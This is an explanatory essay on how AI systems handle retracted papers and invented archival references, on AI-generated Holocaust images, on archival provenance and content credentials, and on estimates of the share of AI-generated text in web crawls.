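A chatbot with web search can check whether a paper has been retracted. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for a topic overview, relevant articles and a summary, then asked whether the journal had retracted the paper and why.

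ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6 each, Perplexity for 5 and Copilot for 4. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all sold as research tools, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. SciSpace included retracted papers without a warning in its overviews for 8 of the 15 topics.

The scoring was strict, since a single wrong answer failed a set of five and "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The sample was small, and a tool could avoid an error in its overview by not mentioning the paper. Copilot's overviews included the fewest unflagged retracted papers (2 of 15), but it was otherwise the weakest of the general chatbots, so its low count may not mean it recognised the retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because several rely on fixed databases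 that are not regularly updated with new retractions.

A test by journalists supports that explanation. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes how, in June 2025, they asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without warning that the papers had been retracted. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only 5 of the same papers.

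Live search therefore helps only if the system also checks for retractions. Otherwise, a search engine may return a retracted paper because it is relevant and highly cited. None of these studies ran a similar test on the newest chatbots, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

### Are retracted papers in the training data?

Gracia searched peS2o, an open collection of academic papers that forms part of a larger training corpus called Dolma, for the titles and years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. He estimates that it contains about 12,229 of them, or roughly one in three. Among health and biology papers, the share was 48%. For 79% of the matches he sampled, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

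The count seems reasonably reliable, although the first check of the matching method failed. Gracia kept the method, tested it on 150 new cases and found 145 correct. Claude, an AI model, did the reading for these checks. Gracia cofounded the company that develops the measuring instrument.

Evidence about commercial models is mostly indirect. In 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to material from nearly 3,000 journals for about $10 million. The archive almost certainly contains retracted papers unless somebody filtered them out, and neither company has publicly described a filter. It may well be better labelled than the open web, since publishers mark retractions on their own copies, but those labels could not cover papers retracted after Microsoft received them. If *Bioengineered* was part of the deal, Microsoft may have received some of the 119 papers that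 the journal retracted in October 2026, with nothing marking them as suspect.

Shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated books and articles, are another possible route. Court filings in a lawsuit by authors against Meta showed that the company had downloaded books from one of them, Library Genesis, which also holds research articles. An article uploaded before its retraction would lack the watermark. But there seems to be no published count of retracted papers in any AI company's download.

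Even if a model's training corpus includes a paper, the model may have learned the paper's claims from another source. The articles in Thelwall and colleagues' test had been widely reported in the news, so ChatGPT could have picked up the claims without training on the papers. Gracia tried to establish a direct link between training text and model output in another field, official corrections to European Union law. He compared a model trained on a legal corpus that contained the uncorrected wording with the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred the uncorrected wording in 53.0% of cases and the general model in 54.6%, so the extra training had no detectable effect of the kind he expected.

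### Filter, label or keep the notice

Developers could cheaply remove retracted papers before training, since the Retraction Watch list is free and machine-readable, and models can learn to write about medicine without fabricated trial data. But other papers would still repeat the retracted claims. Gracia found that 212 of 397 retracted papers (53%) had received at least one citation a year or more after retraction. A model trained on the remaining papers might repeat those claims and be unable to indicate that the originals had been withdrawn. Filtering would also remove plagiarised papers whose findings are correct.

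Adding a short label to a retracted paper, such as a field with the retraction date, would warn the model without removing the text. Gracia's experiments on EU law offer some support. He showed five models an original passage and its official correction and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected text 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage carried its date and the words "original text" or "corrigendum", the four larger models chose correctly in 99 to 100% of cases. This test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and the labels were in the prompt, not the training data. The earlier experiment, which added country labels to news articles during training, produced only a modest gain.

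Keeping the whole notice with the paper would also give the model the reason for the retraction, so it could distinguish a duplicated article from a fabricated one. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". The three models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine full-text answers, a far higher rate than for the famous articles without such a mark. The developer would have to attach the notice after removing repeated passages, because that step might otherwise delete the notice's standard wording.

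For training data, keeping the retraction notice looks best because it preserves both the paper and the correction. However, nobody has compared the three options by training models on each. None of them can cover papers retracted after training, so a chatbot that cites papers also needs to look up each DOI when it answers. Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or flag them clearly. They think general chatbots should mainly flag them, since someone studying history or scientific fraud may have good reason to ask about one.

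### Three withdrawals in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI put a notice on each and revised 14 others.

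This was faster than a journal retraction partly because OpenAI owned all the manuscripts and kept them in one public repository with a history file, so it did not need to negotiate with authors, editors or universities. An error in a proof is also easier to establish than data fabrication, which may require an investigation. Once somebody found the error, OpenAI could trace which other manuscripts depended on it. Journals rarely do this for papers that cite a retracted one.

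The quick withdrawals do not show that the remaining manuscripts are correct. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more. Withdrawing a manuscript also does not recall the copies people have already downloaded. But a crawler had only one day to collect the three papers without a notice, compared with sixteen months for the Cureus article.

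## Generated photographs, invented documents and the provenance practices of archives

Librarians and archivists now lose time on requests for documents that never existed, from people using references that a chatbot made up.

### Requests for records that do not exist

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs some of the world's most used research archives, and by early December 2025 it had posted a warning about requests for records that do not exist. According to its *Important notice*, chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole research platforms. Vergano reports two examples in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

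The notice overstates one point when it says that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Chatbots sometimes reply that they know of no such thing, and some recent models rarely invent references. But the tests that showed this concerned published work. Archival references are probably harder for a model, because a letter in a box in Geneva may never have appeared on the web.

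The ICRC also tells readers that failing to find a reference does not necessarily mean it is withholding the document. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented it. This reassurance matters because someone with a precise catalogue number for a wartime report may well suspect a cover-up when told that no such report exists. An invented journal article is less likely to raise that suspicion.

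Nobody has estimated how common these requests are. Sarah Falls, who runs researcher services at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that ChatGPT now writes an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, and that some of these cite invented works or documents. A chatbot can also write a question about a real record, so the share that concern nonexistent records must be below 15%. On its website, the library reports only that such queries are increasing and that they lead to long, fruitless searches.

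Falls says it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. A published article leaves traces on the publisher's site, in indexes and in many libraries, but a letter exists in one place, often in a folder that the catalogue describes in a single line. A failed catalogue search therefore proves little, and somebody may have to open the box. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the radio station WCMU (2026) that she can only show people where she would expect to find an item and that it isn't there. The automatic reference checks that journals are adopting can't verify what is in a box either. If a historian's footnote cites an invented letter, the error could stay in print until another historian visits the archive.

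The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification, which is reasonable but will affect people whose genuine records are hard to find.

A better remedy may be to let chatbots search the catalogue. In the white paper *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kate Murray of the Library of Congress and the independent scholar Joshua Sternfeld describe the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a chatbot query an outside database. Individual programmers have used it to connect chatbots to the open collections of the Rijksmuseum and the Smithsonian, apparently without the museums' formal endorsement. A chatbot that looks up a reference can find that the catalogue has no such item, but it can't detect what the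 catalogue leaves out. Murray and Sternfeld expect this method to produce more accurate answers but do not cite a test.

### Photographs of scenes that nobody photographed

In July 2025 Facebook users shared a picture of a violinist in a Nazi concentration camp. The caption named him Henek and described him playing Schubert's Serenade in tears as guards led fellow prisoners to the gas chambers. Keating and Gkogkou concluded in *AI images of Holocaust violin players circulate online*, written for the news agency AFP, that the image was probably AI-generated and the man not a real person. The camps did have orchestras, which made the story easier to believe. According to EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist*, other fact-checkers noticed that the violin seemed to have only three strings, and ran the picture through two AI-image detectors, which both rated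 it as very likely generated.

A month earlier the Auschwitz Memorial had asked a Facebook page called "90's History" to stop publishing generated portraits of real victims. The page copied names, dates and biographical facts from the Memorial's own posts and added invented faces, according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025). One portrait supposedly showed Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman who died at Auschwitz and of whom a genuine photograph survives. These posts are harder to detect than Henek's, because a careful reader who looks up the name and dates will find them correct and may then trust the picture as well.

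German memorials, including those at Dachau, Buchenwald and Bergen-Belsen, published an open letter about AI-generated Holocaust images on 13 January 2026. The letter, reproduced in Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), describes generated reunions between prisoners and liberators, and crying children behind barbed wire. Some of this content comes from content farms that want advertising revenue, and some from people who want to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, gave AFP the example of images of well-fed prisoners, which suggest that the camps weren't so bad. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said that some sites were posting such content once a minute, though this was an observation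 rather than a systematic count.

The memorials also argue that users increasingly question authentic documents. That would be the more serious harm, but the letter includes no measurements of it. Wagner sees the results of Holocaust denial and trivialisation in the attitudes of some young visitors, particularly those from rural areas where far-right views dominate, so it is hard to tell how much the images contribute.

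The letter asks platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, let users report it as misinformation, stop it from earning money, label all AI-generated material and work with archives on detection. By 27 January, TikTok had replied that it wanted to stop paying the accounts and introduce automated checks, but no American company had answered, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026).

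Generated images also reach the public through documentaries, which viewers have more reason to trust than a Facebook page. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) recounts how, in 2023, film-makers showed Rachel Antell pictures they had made with AI and planned to use alongside real archival photographs. Antell is an archival producer, who finds and licenses old footage and photographs for films. She founded the Archival Producers Alliance with her colleagues Jen Petrucelli and Stephanie Jenkins. The Alliance's directors wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2025) that in spring 2023 they had begun to see synthetic images and audio in the historical documentaries they worked on. Members also told KQED about films in which AI voices of dead people read out words they had written but never recorded. The best-known example is the 2021 film *Roadrunner*, in which a synthetic Anthony Bourdain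 reads one of his emails without any notice to the audience.

The Alliance has not published a count of such films, so its evidence consists of what its members have seen at work. Its main worry is that other people will reuse the material. The International Documentary Association held a session on the Alliance's draft guidelines, and the announcement warned that generated material shown as real in one film will pass into other films and onto the internet. Antell's account of her trade makes this plausible. In *Rachel Antell and Stephanie Jenkins* (2026), an episode of the podcast Archives in Context, she explained that some productions take images straight from the web and hire an archival producer only at the end, to trace who owns the rights. A generated image copied from an earlier documentary could easily enter a film that way.

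The Alliance accepts some uses of AI, including retouching and restoration, and it approves of *Welcome to Chechnya*, which used AI to hide the faces of people at risk of persecution. It asks film-makers to tell their team and their audience when they use synthetic media.

### How an archive establishes that a record is genuine

Archivists judge an item's authenticity mainly by its history, though they also examine it closely. They call a record authentic if it is what it is claimed to be and nobody has tampered with it. Authenticity does not guarantee that the contents are true, as Murray and Sternfeld stressed in an April 2026 presentation. A genuine letter can be full of lies, and the archive vouches only for its authenticity.

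Archivists first establish who created or gathered the records and for what purpose. They keep one creator's records together, a principle that goes back at least to the nineteenth century. They also keep the records in the creator's original order, so that a letter stays next to its reply. To slip in a fake, a forger would have to make it agree with the records around it.

The chain of custody is the list of everyone who has held the records since they were created. The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought this was a large part of what makes archives trustworthy, because a well-documented history removes the suspicion of tampering. When the records arrive, the archive writes an accession record with the date, the donor and a description of the material. Like the registration time of a DOI, this date doesn't depend on the word of the person who supplied the document.

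For a digital file, the archive also computes a checksum. A program runs all the file's data through a fixed formula and produces a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common formula, the string is 64 characters long, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Staff can repeat the calculation years later:

checksum today = checksum at accession → nobody has changed the file since accession

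| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who created or collected the records | Whether that person made each item, or was honest |
| Original order | How the creator arranged and used them | Whether somebody added an item before the transfer |
| Chain of custody | Who could have altered them, and when | Anything before the first documented holder |
| Accession record | That the item existed by that date | How much older it is |
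| Checksum | That the file has not changed since | Whether it was genuine to begin with |

Anyone who controls both a file and its stored checksum can also replace both. From 2017 to 2019 the UK National Archives, the University of Surrey and other partners tested a remedy called ARCHANGEL. Several archives kept the checksums in a shared blockchain ledger so that no single archive could quietly change an entry. The system worked on a small video collection, limited to 256 minutes, but each institution needs the staff and equipment to run it.

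Starling Lab, founded by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, is developing similar methods to protect 56,000 recorded testimonies of Holocaust survivors. A ledger entry helps protect recordings this old from false claims that they are AI fabrications, because anyone making such a claim would have to explain how a recording's checksum matches one registered years earlier.

The steps work best if the archive asks questions before it accepts a gift, while the donor is still available. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) announces a free toolkit with questions about authenticity to ask before accessioning and a shared vocabulary for describing material that AI has made or altered. The toolkit concentrates on film and sound collections.

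### A generated photograph and a novelist's chatbot transcripts

Suppose a retired teacher saved the picture of the violinist Henek from Facebook in July 2025, in a folder with scans of her family's photographs from wartime Poland. In 2030 her children give her hard drive to a local archive, and nobody remembers where the picture came from.

The archive can correctly trace the collection to the teacher who gathered it, but that does not show who made this picture. The original order is also misleading, because the fake sits among genuine scans. The archivist should still leave it there, because the file's date and any other downloads from that month may show that it came from the web. Rearranging the folder could destroy that evidence.

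Checking the chain of custody is the most useful step. The family's photographs have a history before 2025, perhaps an album, prints with writing on the back or relatives who remember them. The picture of the violinist has no history before the teacher downloaded it, which leaves a gap of about eighty years. The gap alone proves nothing, since genuine photographs also turn up without a history, but the archivist should not date the picture to the 1940s on the family's word.

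If an archive acquires a photograph in 2030, the accession record shows only that the picture existed by then, long after image generators became common. An accession date of 2005 would have removed the suspicion that it was AI-generated, much as text collected before 2022 is unlikely to come from a chatbot. A checksum can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the archive recorded it, even if the picture is fake.

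The archivist therefore needs evidence from outside the collection. A search for other copies should find the fact-checks and the Memorial's statement. The missing string is also a clue, but newer image generators make fewer such mistakes, and detectors wrongly flag some real photographs and miss some generated ones. An archivist who skipped the search might catalogue the file as "Violinist, Auschwitz, about 1943" and give it the archive's authority. Described as "AI-generated image, saved from Facebook, July 2025", the same file would be a good record of what people shared that summer.

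Murray and Sternfeld also describe a librarian who receives chatbot transcripts that document an author's creative process. Everyone knows that a model wrote half the text, but the librarian still has to establish whether the transcripts are complete and unaltered.

Saved conversations between a novelist and a model have two contributors, so the librarian should record the model's name and version as well as the novelist's name. If the novelist exported the conversations from her account, the file probably includes the time of each message, which preserves the original order. If she pasted them into a word processor, she may have left out whatever embarrassed her. The chain of custody runs from the company's servers to the novelist's computer and then to the library. She could have edited the text while it was on her computer, perhaps to look less dependent on the model than she was. Neither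 the accession record nor the checksum can show what she changed before the transfer.

The librarian can check the transcript against dated drafts of the novel. If a sentence from the chatbot's reply of 3 March first appears in the draft of 4 March, the transcript is probably genuine. Putting the same prompts to the same chatbot wouldn't settle the question, because a model's wording is partly random and the exact answer may never come back. Companies also eventually withdraw old versions. The librarian should leave the model's mistakes uncorrected. A transcript that contains an invented citation is an authentic record of a false statement, and correcting the citation would be tampering with that record.

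### What a content credential proves

A content credential is meant to record a file's provenance inside the file when it is created. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard. The similarly named Content Authenticity Initiative is a separate community that Adobe founded in 2019 to promote the technology, according to IPTC's *C2PA FAQs*. Google's Pixel 10 phones, some Sony cameras, Ring doorbells and various Adobe programs already support credentials to some degree.

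It works in four steps:

1. The camera or program writes a statement, called a manifest, which can include the time, the device, the location and whether AI made the image.
2. It computes a checksum of the image and adds this to the manifest, which ties the statement to that image.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret digital key. The accompanying certificate identifies the key's holder, which is often the company behind the camera or software and not the photographer.
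4. Anyone who receives the file can use free software to recompute the checksum, test the signature and see whether the certificate is on a list of trusted ones.

An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest for each saved version. The manifest lists the changes, such as a colour adjustment, names the software and refers to the previous manifest. Each program signs its manifest with its own key, so the log may contain signatures from several companies. The log is complete only if every program used to edit the file adds a manifest.

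| What happens to the file | What a checker finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody alters it | A valid credential |
| A program that ignores credentials changes the pixels and leaves the manifest in place | A mismatch between image and manifest |
| A social media site re-encodes it, or a user takes a screenshot | No credential |
| Somebody signs a fake with a stolen key | A valid credential, until the issuer revokes the certificate |
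| A camera photographs a generated picture on a screen | Probably a valid credential, since the camera did take the photograph |

Most of these outcomes appear in *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft guideline from FADGI, a group of US federal agencies that sets standards for digitising collections. It describes complete removal of the data as the most common form of tampering, and one that often happens by accident when people post a file on social media.

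A missing credential is therefore not evidence that a photograph is fake, because many genuine photographs lack one too. C2PA describes its scheme as opt-in, and no photograph from the 1940s came with a signed manifest. Photographers may also have good reason to remove the data, since a time, a place and a name can endanger them or the people in the picture. Even if a generator had attached a credential to the picture of the violinist, posting it on Facebook might well have removed it, and checking software could not then have distinguished the fake from a genuine wartime scan.

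A valid credential shows which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but it does not show whether the photographed scene was staged. Credentials work well for identifying generated images whose makers don't want to hide their origin, but a forger can remove the credential.

Digital signatures may be more useful to archives for the material they release than for the material they acquire. An archive usually has good records of its own holdings, but these stay in its database when somebody copies an image to another site. Murray and Sternfeld suggest signing the copies that archives release, so that each includes a statement that it is, say, an access copy of an item in a particular collection. Newspapers and film-makers who download the copy directly could then check it, but people who see it on social media probably couldn't.

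### What the Library of Congress paper asks of institutions

The Library of Congress has led a working group on the C2PA standard since January 2025, according to *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025). Murray and Sternfeld's white paper came out of the group in February 2026, and the Library publicised it on its blog on 14 April.

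The paper calls on libraries, archives and museums to research how to extend their existing principles to AI, work together to avoid duplicating effort, press technology companies for open standards that suit these institutions, and share results quickly, including failures. It takes no position for or against using AI and sets no specific requirements, and Murray warned readers of the blog that it is not a "how-to" manual. For an institution with little money, the minimum is to read a few articles, talk to colleagues or attend a workshop.

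That is a modest request, and compliance would be hard to check. The caution is understandable because small archives have few staff, and a standard they adopt this year may be obsolete in three years. Murray and Sternfeld also warn that an archive which leaves verification to a software company may lose the ability to do it itself. But they argue that institutions which wait may have to accept rules that the industry wrote without them. C2PA did adopt some of the working group's comments in a later version of the standard.

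FADGI's draft of 26 August 2026, to which Murray contributed, is much more concrete. It sets out six criteria, each with four levels, and lets institutions decide how far to go. One criterion covers recording the use of AI. At level 1, an institution decides when staff should record it. At level 2, staff note at least what the AI did and which person or program was responsible. Level 3 adds standard fields, such as the model and its version, and at level 4 the institution checks that staff have filled these in correctly.

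The draft also defines three terms that archives could use in catalogues. A recording is "AI-assisted" if software only reduced the noise, a photograph is "AI-modified" if a program filled in a torn corner with invented detail, and the violinist is "AI-generated". "AI-modified" matters most for archives themselves, because a well-meaning restorer who fills in the torn corner without recording it contaminates a genuine photograph.

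FADGI's best idea for the teacher's hard drive and the novelist's transcripts is to sort information into three groups: what the archive has verified, what an identified person has asserted, and what nobody can check. The date the archive received the hard drive belongs in the first group. The children's belief that the picture of the violinist is a family photograph would belong in the second, and should stay there however sincere they are.

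A small archive can log AI edits without credentials if it already uses PREMIS, a long-established standard for preservation records. The draft includes a table that matches C2PA's fields with those of PREMIS, but entries logged this way would lack the signature that lets outsiders verify them.

Several web addresses in the draft contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, which suggests that somebody used the chatbot to find or check sources. This use is harmless, and the sources are well known, but it shows how easily AI enters even the preparation of guidance on documenting AI use. Murray and Sternfeld's slides are a good model for disclosure, with "Image generated by Nano Banana" beside the pictures that Google's image generator made.

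Adoption is hard to judge because the FADGI guideline was still a draft for public comment in August, and there seems to be no published count of institutions that have started to sign files or record AI use in response to either document. But archivists have shown interest. The Association of Moving Image Archivists held a one-day online symposium on the subject on 30 September, announced in AMIA's *Archives & GenAI* (2026). The US Department of Defense's guidance note *Content Credentials* reports that the C2PA specification was on a fast track to become an international standard, which should make it easier for archives to buy software that supports it.

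### Whether archives should keep generated material

The German memorials want platforms to remove generated images that lack a label. Historians who study the 2020s will want to see those images to learn what people were shown about the Holocaust and what some of them believed. Both wishes are reasonable, and an archive can help satisfy them by keeping copies of the images that platforms remove.

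Archives already hold forgeries for this reason. The German Federal Archives, for example, keep the forged Hitler diaries that the magazine *Stern* published in 1983. The diaries are worthless as evidence about Hitler but useful for studying the forger, the magazine and the public. An archive can likewise keep the violinist without breaching its duty of authenticity, because that duty concerns what the catalogue claims about an item.

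A historian could learn little from the image file alone, because most of the evidence is in the post around it: the account that published it, the caption, the date, the number of shares and the replies from people who believed it or didn't. An archive would have to save all of this before the platform took the post down. The memorials have already asked platforms to work with them and with archives on detection, and that cooperation could include handing over copies of the posts the platforms remove.

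No archive could keep everything that people generate with AI. Antell often cites an estimate that people generated 15 billion images in a single recent year, nearly as many as photographers took in the first 150 years of photography. Most of those images have nothing to do with history, but those that do would still be too many to keep. A sample of typical posts and a fuller set of the most widely shared ones would probably serve historians better than a huge unsorted collection. Text presents the same problem. Murray and Sternfeld ask which parts of the work of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, an archive should preserve when people commission more of it than anyone can read.

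The dignity of victims is a stronger objection to keeping these images than the cost. Helena Waterman-de Jong's relatives might reasonably object to a public institution preserving a fake portrait of her. Archives could restrict such portraits to researchers with a good reason to see them, as they already do with other sensitive records.

Generated images in an archive could also end up in training data. According to Antell, AI companies have offered to digitise archives' collections for free in exchange for permission to scrape them, and many small archives are short of money. An image file and its catalogue description are often stored separately. If a company took only the file, a later model could learn what Neuengamme looked like from a generated scene. Some producers are less worried. Charlotte Buchen Khadra told KQED that archives can guard their material too closely and that AI might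 make it easier to search.

The Hamburg memorials' page with the open letter shows a generated picture of a prisoner and soldiers, supposedly at Neuengamme, with the words "Fake AI images distort history" printed on it. An archive could take the same precaution with every copy of a generated image it releases, and keep an unmarked original offline. Someone could still crop the words out, but a label in the picture survives the screenshots and re-encoding that remove a content credential.

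## How much of the crawled web is AI-generated

Web crawls collect billions of pages without checking where they came from, so researchers can only estimate how many AI wrote. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because researchers count different things. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, well above even the highest of these estimates. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) compares that forecast with early measurements.

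### Five million pages from 71 crawls

The estimate of one page in four comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the most thorough study so far. Adam Visokay, Soumyakanti Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They sorted the websites in each crawl into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the best-linked sites, so they took every site in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excluded 42% of captures.

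An estimated 23.6% of the qualifying pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It can include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, so the share that models wrote wholly or mainly must be lower.

The share also varies with how well linked a site is. It was 11.6% in the top tier, about 900 sites including Harvard, the Internet Archive and Wix, and 27.5% in the lowest tier, which contains 90% of all sites. The two lowest tiers, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant, supplied 79% of the total increase since December 2021. The gap barely changed (11.1% against 26.7%) when Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and types of web address,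 so these factors do not explain it.

University and government sites have less AI text than commercial ones. The estimate was 29.5% for .com addresses, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. This is mildly reassuring for historians and scientists, who rely more on official and academic sites than on commercial ones, but less so for anyone building a training corpus, because the two least-linked tiers supply 70.5% of the qualifying pages.

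### How to correct for a detector's mistakes

Nobody can establish who wrote five million pages, so these studies all use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Detectors make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The pages it flags are therefore a mixture:

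flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the true share, a result that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests and call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The main detector in the study, Open Pangram, caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in tests and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages that people had written, so its specificity was 95.5%. Suppose it flags 250 out of 1,000 English pages:

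(0.25 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.205 / 0.68 ≈ 30%

About 300 of the 1,000 pages therefore contain AI text. The detector finds roughly 219 of them and wrongly flags 31 human pages. When AI text is rare, the correction lowers the estimate instead of raising it. If the detector flagged only 60 of the 1,000 pages, the formula would put the share with AI text at 2.2%, and nearly three quarters of the flags would be false.

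Visokay and colleagues apply the same logic in a larger statistical model that estimates the error rates and the true share together. The model lets specificity vary by language, page length, type of address and tier, and it adds a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text.

The team measured the false-alarm rate on pages that Common Crawl captured before 2022. Capable chatbots did not exist then, so almost every flag on those pages must be a mistake. These pages are a better control than test essays because they come from the same web as the pages under study, with the same menus, templates and odd formatting. The team had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human test texts, but the detector flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these flags were errors, the team ran a newer commercial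 detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Some of the old pages probably did contain text from early models such as GPT-2, and counting that text as detector error slightly lowers the later estimates.

The team couldn't use old pages to measure how much AI text a detector misses, so it tested Open Pangram on texts known to come from models. The detector caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts, depending on the collection. The team left out a collection that resembled the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the average sensitivity to about 90% and lowered the estimated share of AI text by around a fifth.

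The greatest uncertainty is whether detector error rates from 2019–2021 still apply. If a detector flags more pages in 2026, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be making more mistakes on recent human writing, perhaps because people have picked up chatbot phrases. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed constant. Every version of their model that made this assumption and let the share of AI text change over time put that share between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot where one error rate could drift gradually, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, because the model could treat the latest rise in flags as detector error.

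The single shift is a reasonable choice, but the published margin of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in that choice. The second detector, Binoculars, is not much help either, since in the latest crawls it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The best available estimate is about a quarter, but the true figure is more likely to be well below that than well above it.

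### Why other studies get 10%, 35% and 50%

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, but their comparable figure for English-only pages a month later was 32.8%.

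The largest known reason is the choice of pages. Bestvater and colleagues set no minimum length, so they included many pages with little text. If 58% of English captures qualify under the stricter rule and the rest contain no AI text, 32.8% of qualifying pages becomes about 19% of all English captures. The study also used Common Crawl's extracted plain text, which usually includes menus and footers that people wrote or a template supplied, and these may dilute the signs of AI.

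Correcting for detector error would close only a little of the gap. Pew Research Center reports a false-alarm rate of around 1% before ChatGPT. Correcting for that rate and a sensitivity of 72.5% raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. The true sensitivity may have been lower, because the low false-alarm rate suggests a stricter setting, which would miss more AI text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of all English captures. They write that this range "brackets" the Pew figure, but Pew's 10% falls below it, and some of the difference remains unexplained.

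In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied only new pages, taking monthly samples of English pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran a commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, about 35% contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The Archive may first capture a page long after its publication, so some of these pages were probably written before chatbots existed.

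The Pew study also found 35%, among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly a coincidence, because Dolezal and colleagues measured single months in 2025, while the Pew figure covers dated pages published between December 2022 and July 2026, including early 2023, when AI text was still rare. If the share of AI text kept rising, it must be above 35% among the newest dated pages. Only 10 to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and those pages are not typical of the web.

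The highest estimate is for articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl that had a date and at least 100 words. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran three detectors on each article and counted it as AI-generated if AI appeared to have written most of it. The share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then levelled off at 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026.

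Detector error hardly affects this figure. Graphite found false-alarm rates below 2% on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and average miss rates below 2% on articles it had generated with three recent models. It did not test chatbot drafts that people had edited, so it may have missed some of those.

| Study | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All crawled English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
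| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages in any language with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles written mostly by AI | Early 2026 | 50% |

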